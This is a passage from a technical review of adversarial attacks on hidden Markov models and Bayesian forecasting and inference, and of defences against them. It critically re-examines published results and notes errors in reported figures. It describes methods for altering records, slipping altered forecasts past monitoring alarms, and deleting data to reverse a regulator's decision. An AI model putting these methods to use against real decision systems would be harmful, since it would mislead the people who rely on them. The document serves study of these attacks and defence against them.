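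| Objective | $w_1$, $w_2$ | Effect | Share altered | Expected utility | Utility of leaving the text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State attraction | 1, 5 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| State attraction | 2, 1 | 0.77 | 13% | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| State repulsion | 1, 5 | 0.00 | 0% | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| State repulsion | 2, 1 | 0.00 | 100% | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Distribution disruption | 1, 5 | 1.47 | 1% | −0.03 | 0 |
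| Distribution disruption | 2, 1 | 11.21 | 77% | −0.59 | 0 |
| Path attraction | 1, 5 | 0.53 | 0% | 12.17 | 12.17 |
| Path attraction | 2, 1 | 0.71 | 74% | 10.08 | 24.34 |

In three of the eight cases, no attack could have been worthwhile. In the first state-attraction case and the first state-repulsion case, the weights were 1 and 5, so the attacker could gain at most 1 from changing the probability of a single tag, while altering one word carried a penalty of 5. In the second state-repulsion case, the unwanted tag started with a probability of only 7%, so the attacker could gain at most 0.14 from an alteration that carried a penalty of 1.

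Two of the entries for the share of words altered are almost certainly mistakes. Altering all 30 words in the second state-repulsion case would have subtracted 30 from the utility, but the reported utility of −0.14 is exactly the score for altering none. In the successful state-attraction case, 13% would mean about four words, but the printed sentence has one changed word, and the reported utility is also consistent with one change.

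The figures for distribution disruption are consistent with each other, but the search performed badly. With weights of 1 and 5, the figures fit an average of 0.3 altered words per run, which would happen if three of the ten runs changed one word each. That implies a divergence of about 4.9 for each altered word. With weights of 2 and 1, one such alteration would have scored about 8.8. The search instead altered about 23 words and scored −0.59, less than the attacker would have scored by doing nothing.

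There are only 8,970 ways to alter a single word of this text. Checking them all would have provided a useful benchmark, but Caballero and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

Even the successful attack is a questionable example of fooling a tagger, because "U.s." is a proper noun and the model tagged it correctly. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models*, identify this as a particular difficulty in attacking taggers and parsers. Unlike a small change to an image, which usually leaves the correct label the same, changing a word can change the correct analysis of the sentence. The analysis of the original sentence therefore cannot be used to judge the altered one.

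Han and colleagues compared the parser under attack with two other parsers. They looked for sentences that the two reference parsers analysed in the same way but the target parser analysed differently. When the reference parsers agreed, the target parser made at least one error in 89% of the altered sentences, compared with 41% of the originals. Human annotators found errors in 72% of a sample of 50 altered sentences.

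Caballero and colleagues have a partial answer to this objection, because their attacker aims to mislead the decision maker about the original record. Someone who took the altered text as genuine would be wrong about the original's fifth word. Their comparison with adversarial images is less convincing, because the object in those images stays the same and the classifier misidentifies it. A closer parallel would be an attack that changed one word and made the model mistag a different, unaltered one.

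### Attracting a path

The paper calls the effects of even minor alterations "devastating". This fits the best attacks on the small model and some cases of state repulsion, but not path attraction. In the larger tests, the normalised Hamming distance from the attacker's target (also used in the tagging table) barely fell, and heavy alteration often went with a larger distance.

In the 20-state tests, the unaltered record had a distance of 0.950, meaning that it matched the target at one time step out of 20. The best average for any method was 0.940. In the model with 30 states and 10 observations, three methods left the record unaltered, at a distance of 0.900, while the other two altered 15% and 46% of it and ended at about 0.92. Distances were lowest in the model with 10 states and 30 symbols, at 0.61 to 0.72, but the paper doesn't give the distance for the unaltered record.

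Caballero and colleagues plausibly attribute the weak results in the 20-state tests to the weights, but they state the reason backwards. They write that the attack cost less than its reward, which would have encouraged the attacker to alter more data.

Another problem appears in the tagging results, where the search improved its proxy for the attacker's goal but moved the decoded tags further from the target. With weights of 1 and 5, the search did not change the text, and 53% of the decoded tags differed from the target. With weights of 2 and 1, it altered about 22 words, and the share rose to 71%. Yet the reported utilities imply that the proxy $f_1$, a sum of Viterbi probabilities, rose from 12.2 to about 16.1.

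Koch's direct measure avoids this mismatch. Koch varies the numbers of hidden states and observable symbols and compares three search methods: genetic algorithms, simulated annealing and tabu search (which keeps a list of recent moves to avoid repeating them). The thesis abstract reports a preliminary finding that some combinations of model and attack method can severely degrade an HMM's performance, but gives no figures. The finding is for a white-box attacker and does not show that a grey-box attacker could do the same.

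## Defending time-series models against altered data

Caballero and colleagues conclude that HMMs need more robust inference algorithms, but they do not test any defence. They call for research on attacks against parameter learning, in particular the Baum–Welch algorithm, which estimates $\pi$, $A$ and $B$ from example records. They suspect that this algorithm is vulnerable because their attacks worked on a trained HMM. This is weak evidence, since those attacks alter only the record being analysed, not the training data. They also suggest extending the attacks to related models such as the Kalman filter, which tracks a hidden quantity that varies continuously, like an aircraft's position. Koch mentions larger models and added noise as possible ways to make HMMs more resilient.

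### Averaging over possible clean data

Ríos Insua, Naveiro and their co-authors had already developed an ARA defence for classifiers. Suppose a spam filter receives a message $x'$ that someone may have altered. An ordinary filter classifies $x'$ as it stands. The defended filter considers every original message $x$ that could lie behind it, and averages the classifications:

$$p(y \mid x') = \sum_x p(y \mid x)\, p(x \mid x'), \qquad p(x \mid x') \propto p(x' \mid x)\, p(x)$$

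Here $y$ is the label (spam or legitimate), $p(x)$ is how common the original message $x$ is, and $p(x' \mid x)$ is the probability that an attacker who started with $x$ would send $x'$. ARA supplies this last term by simulating attackers with different aims and beliefs. If a message advertises pills but also contains a word typical of legitimate mail, a spammer would have had a reason to add that word, so the version without it gets more weight.

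The method assumes that the label depends only on the original message. The same assumption suits an attack on an HMM, because the hidden states produced the true observations before the attacker changed them. The corresponding formula sums over all possible clean records $x$ that could lie behind the observed record $y$:

$$P(Q_t = i \mid y) \propto \sum_x P(Q_t = i,\, x)\; p(y \mid x)$$

### An illustration with the three-state model

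The following calculations illustrate the idea and are not published results. The simplest assumption about tampering is that each symbol is replaced independently with probability 0.1, and that the replacement is equally likely to be any of the six symbols. The sum over clean records then reduces to a small change in the emission matrix, with each entry $b_{ik}$ becoming

$$b'_{ik} = 0.9\, b_{ik} + \frac{0.1}{6}$$

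The decision maker can run the standard algorithms with this new matrix. In the earlier example, changing the third observation from 6 to 1 gave state 1 a probability of 0.82 at time 3. With the new matrix, that probability falls to 0.57, and the probability of state 2 rises from 0.04 to 0.34. The defence has little effect on clean data, where the probability of state 2 falls from 0.95 to 0.94.

The improvement comes from raising the near-zero probability that the attack exploited. The chance of state 2 showing symbol 1 rises from 0.1% to 1.8%, so that symbol now favours state 1 over state 2 by a factor of 37 instead of 699. But state 1 is still the most likely state, and would remain so, by 50% to 43%, even if the decision maker assumed a replacement probability of 0.2.

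A strategic attacker chooses alterations that support one another instead of replacing symbols independently. If the attacker changes both the third and fourth observations to symbol 1, the new matrix gives state 1 a probability of 0.95, almost the same as the 0.96 without any defence. Random replacement would change both observations to symbol 1 with a probability of only 1 in 3,600, so the calculation attributes the two symbols to state 1 instead of to tampering.

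The decision maker does much better with a model of the attacker's goals. The table gives the probability of state 2 at time 3, which is 0.95 given the true record. For each column, the last row is based on an assumed 10% chance that the attacker succeeds in making exactly that alteration and a 90% chance of no attack.

| Decision maker's assumption | Third observation changed | Third and fourth changed |
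|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Independent random replacement | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| 10% chance of this exact attack | 0.77 | 0.67 |

The last row makes the defence look better than it would be in practice, because the decision maker has correctly guessed the attacker's target, timing and choice of symbol. A realistic model would spread the 10% over many possible attacks. Suspecting an attack can also lead to mistakes. If the record with symbol 1 at time 3 were genuine, the decision maker would still conclude that state 2 was more likely, and would probably be wrong.

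Modelling a strategic attacker is also much harder computationally. The alterations are no longer independent, so changing the emission matrix is not enough. The decision maker has to consider whole clean records and predict what the attacker would do with each. Unless the record is very short, there are too many possible clean records to list, so the decision maker would have to sample them. An attacker who knew about the defence would plan around it, and the decision maker would have to model that too.

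An older approach does not need a model of the attacker. *Algorithms for Hidden Markov Models With Imprecisely Specified Parameters* (Mauá, De Campos and Antonucci, 2014) describes HMMs that use sets of probability distributions instead of single ones, and can suspend judgment when the evidence is too weak. If the decision maker allowed state 2 to emit symbol 1 with any probability from 0.001 to 0.05, then after the one-symbol attack state 1 would be more probable under some values in that range and state 2 under others, so the decision maker would draw no conclusion. That would stop an attacker who wanted the decision maker to infer state 1, but might satisfy one who only wanted to hide state 2.

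### A more general Bayesian defence

Arce and colleagues extend the averaging defence from classifiers to Bayesian predictive models in general, including regression. They call $p(x' \mid x)$ an adversarial channel, which can be random noise, a known attack with random variation, a mixture of attacks, or a neural network that learns to generate attacks.

One version of their defence works at prediction time, using a model trained in the usual way. It treats the training examples as candidates for the clean input and gives more weight to those the channel is more likely to turn into the observed input. This requires the whole training set during use, as well as the probability that the channel would produce a given alteration, which has no closed form for many realistic attacks.

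The other version works during training. The model imagines an altered copy $x'_i$ of each training example $x_i$ and learns to predict the correct label from it, averaging over possible alterations:

$$p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta) = \int p(y_i \mid x'_i, \theta)\; p(x'_i \mid x_i, \theta)\, dx'_i$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Training takes more computation, but prediction is as fast as with an undefended model, and the channel only has to be something the trainer can simulate.

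The researchers tested both versions on images of handwritten digits. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under a 50-step attack that adjusts each image to increase the model's error.

| Model | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96% | 6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87% | 14% |
| Training-time defence, one-step attacks plus noise | 96% | 67% |
| Training-time defence, mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% |
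| Prediction-time defence, adaptive version | 89% | 81% |

The prediction-time defence did best under attack but lost accuracy on clean images, which the authors attribute to averaging too broadly. Standard adversarial training looks unusually weak here, probably because it used only one-step attacks. The model in the third row is a fairer test of their idea because it also trained on one-step attacks, but with random noise added. The noise alone seems to account for most of the gain.

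This framework suits HMMs well in one respect, because it deals with data that an attacker alters after training, as in the attacks by Caballero and colleagues. However, the experiments cover images and tables of measurements, not sequences. For an HMM, the channel would have to describe coordinated changes to a whole record, which is the difficult part of the three-state illustration.

### Discarding and down-weighting suspicious data

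Other researchers try to limit the damage from bad observations without predicting what an attacker wants. In *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation*, Fang, Blum and colleagues (2025) discard suspicious sensor readings before an estimation algorithm uses them. They estimate sequences of states, such as a vehicle's position and velocity, and do not use HMMs. They assume that an attacker can replace any sensor's readings with any values and can switch to different sensors at every time step. They also assume that the defender does not know how many sensors are under attack.

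Their method first uses an anomaly detector, trained on clean data, to reject sequences unlike those in the training set. An attacker can get past this detector by substituting a plausible sequence that describes a different journey. A second check therefore compares each remaining reading with a prediction of what an unattacked sensor would report, based on earlier readings that the system accepted. The estimation algorithm receives only the readings that pass.

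When the attacker did not know how the protection worked, the estimates were nearly identical to those of a system given the list of sensors to ignore. To protect against attackers who do know, the researchers added checks that made the worst-case loss of accuracy much smaller when many sensors were under attack and reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack. They derived the worst possible attack on their method mathematically, which is more informative than trying a selection of attacks. However, the method relies on groups of sensors that measure the same thing. The HMM attacked by Caballero and colleagues has only one observation per time step, so discarding an observation leaves only those at neighbouring time steps as evidence.

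*Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* keeps every observation but gives less weight to surprising ones. An infinite HMM can add new states as data arrive, instead of having a fixed number. When the model updates its estimate of what a state produces, it multiplies the log-likelihood of observation $y$ by

$$W^2 = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 / c^2}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the state's prediction, the distance is scaled by the expected noise, and $c$ controls how quickly the weight falls. The paper proves that this alone does not make the model robust. A single extreme value can still cause the model to invent a new state to explain it. The method therefore collects observations in short batches before deciding whether the state has changed. Larger batches protect against longer runs of bad data but delay the detection of real changes.

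The method reduced the error in forecasting the next observation by up to 67% compared with other online Bayesian methods, in tests on financial order books, hourly electricity demand and an artificial system. This result concerns outliers, which the paper defines as observations that the assumed process did not generate and that may be arbitrarily large. But an attacker does not need to insert extreme values, and an HMM with a fixed list of symbols may not have any.

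Suppose the decision maker in the three-state model discards any observation that has less than a 5% chance of appearing given the rest of the record. If the attacker changes only the third observation to symbol 1, its chance is 2.6%, so the rule removes it. The remaining four observations give state 2 a probability of 0.93, close to the correct 0.95. If the attacker also changes the fourth observation, each false symbol makes the other more likely, and their chances are 45% and 52%. The least likely observation is now the genuine second one, at 9%, so the rule discards nothing and state 1 has a probability of 0.96.

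### Attacks on decisions

A distorted probability matters mainly when it leads someone to make a worse decision, so the attacker in Naveiro's *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (2021) targets the decision. This attacker knows the decision maker's model, data and utility function, as an insider might, and alters recent observations to change which choice looks best.

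In one example, a company must decide whether to pay 100 to place an advertisement on a web page. It earns 0.95 per visitor, so the advertisement pays only if the page attracts more than about 105 visitors at the chosen time. The forecast from the true data is around 80. The attacker adds fake visits during the last 20 of 500 time steps, which pushes the forecast above 105, and the company buys an advertisement that it should expect to lose money on.

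In the other example, a supermarket uses daily sales to decide how much of a product to stock for the weekend. Altering three weeks of sales figures cuts the best order from 136 units to 116. (The paper describes the goal as a cut of at least 20%, but this is a cut of 20 units, or 15%.)

In both examples, the decision maker monitors the model for signs that its forecasts have stopped working, and the attacks avoid triggering the alarm. In the supermarket example, the attacker lowers the weekend sales figures gradually so that the model adapts. Naveiro also tried making the changes as small as possible. This led to the same order of 116 units but would have triggered the alarm, so the smallest changes are not always the hardest to detect.

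### Deleting data to change a decision

Naveiro and Caballero later moved from altering the data that a model analyses to altering the data from which it learns. In Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, the attacker cannot invent or edit observations, but can delete some and duplicate others. Each observation $X_i$ gets a whole-number weight $w_i$, where 0 means deleted, 1 means unchanged and 2 or more means duplicated. The decision maker, who does not suspect anything, then computes a weighted posterior distribution for the parameters $\theta$:

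$$\pi_w(\theta \mid X) \propto \pi(\theta) \prod_i \pi(X_i \mid \theta)^{w_i}$$

Here $\pi(\theta)$ is the prior and $\pi(X_i \mid \theta)$ is the likelihood of one observation. The attacker looks for weights that bring this posterior close to a chosen target, with limits on the total number of changes and on the number of copies of any observation. The attacker must specify a complete target distribution, even if only one feature of it matters.

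Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, remove that requirement. Their attacker can target a single average, or a decision. If $g(\theta)$ is the advantage of the action that the attacker wants to prevent over the one the attacker prefers, the decision changes once the posterior average of $g$ falls below zero. The effect of a small change in one observation's weight is

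$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\, \mathbb{E}_w[g(\theta)] = \operatorname{Cov}_w\!\left(g(\theta),\; \log \pi(X_i \mid \theta)\right)$$

The attacker can estimate this covariance from posterior samples. Deleting an observation with a large positive covariance should lower the average of $g$. The covariances change with the posterior, so the better search methods keep recalculating them.

The main example uses a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 Minnesota homes. A regulator must decide whether a new home in Lake County needs work costing 2,000 to reduce radon. With the full data, the expected health cost of doing nothing is about 2,188, so the regulator should order the work. A developer who wants to avoid the work may delete survey entries, but only from other counties. Deleting seven homes, or 0.76% of the data, lowers the expected health cost to about 1,976 and reverses the decision.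 The deletions affect Lake County because the model uses data from all counties to estimate radon levels in each.

The authors chose Lake County because the decision there was fairly close. They also assumed that the attacker knows the data, the model and the regulator's utility function. The result shows that a close decision can depend on very few observations, but not that most decisions do. In their other real-data example, the attacker had to delete 20 of 152 soil samples (13%) to remove most of the evidence that frequent flooding was associated with higher zinc levels.

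Naveiro and colleagues point out that the same calculation can serve as an audit. One simple version of their attack is nearly the same as an existing statistical test of whether a few observations drive a conclusion. Before acting, the regulator could search for the smallest set of deletions that would reverse the decision. If that set is small, the decision is fragile, whether or not anyone has tampered with the data. The search methods are approximate, though, so the decision may be fragile even if they find no small set.

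Both papers concern regression and hierarchical models, not HMMs. The weighted posterior treats observations as independent once the parameters are known, which is not true of successive observations in an HMM record. It could apply to a training set of many separate records, with one weight per record, so it could be a starting point for the research on parameter learning that Caballero and colleagues called for in 2024. A defence would need further work. Naveiro and colleagues note that existing Bayesian defences, including the one by Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, cover data altered at prediction time but not yet poisoned training data.
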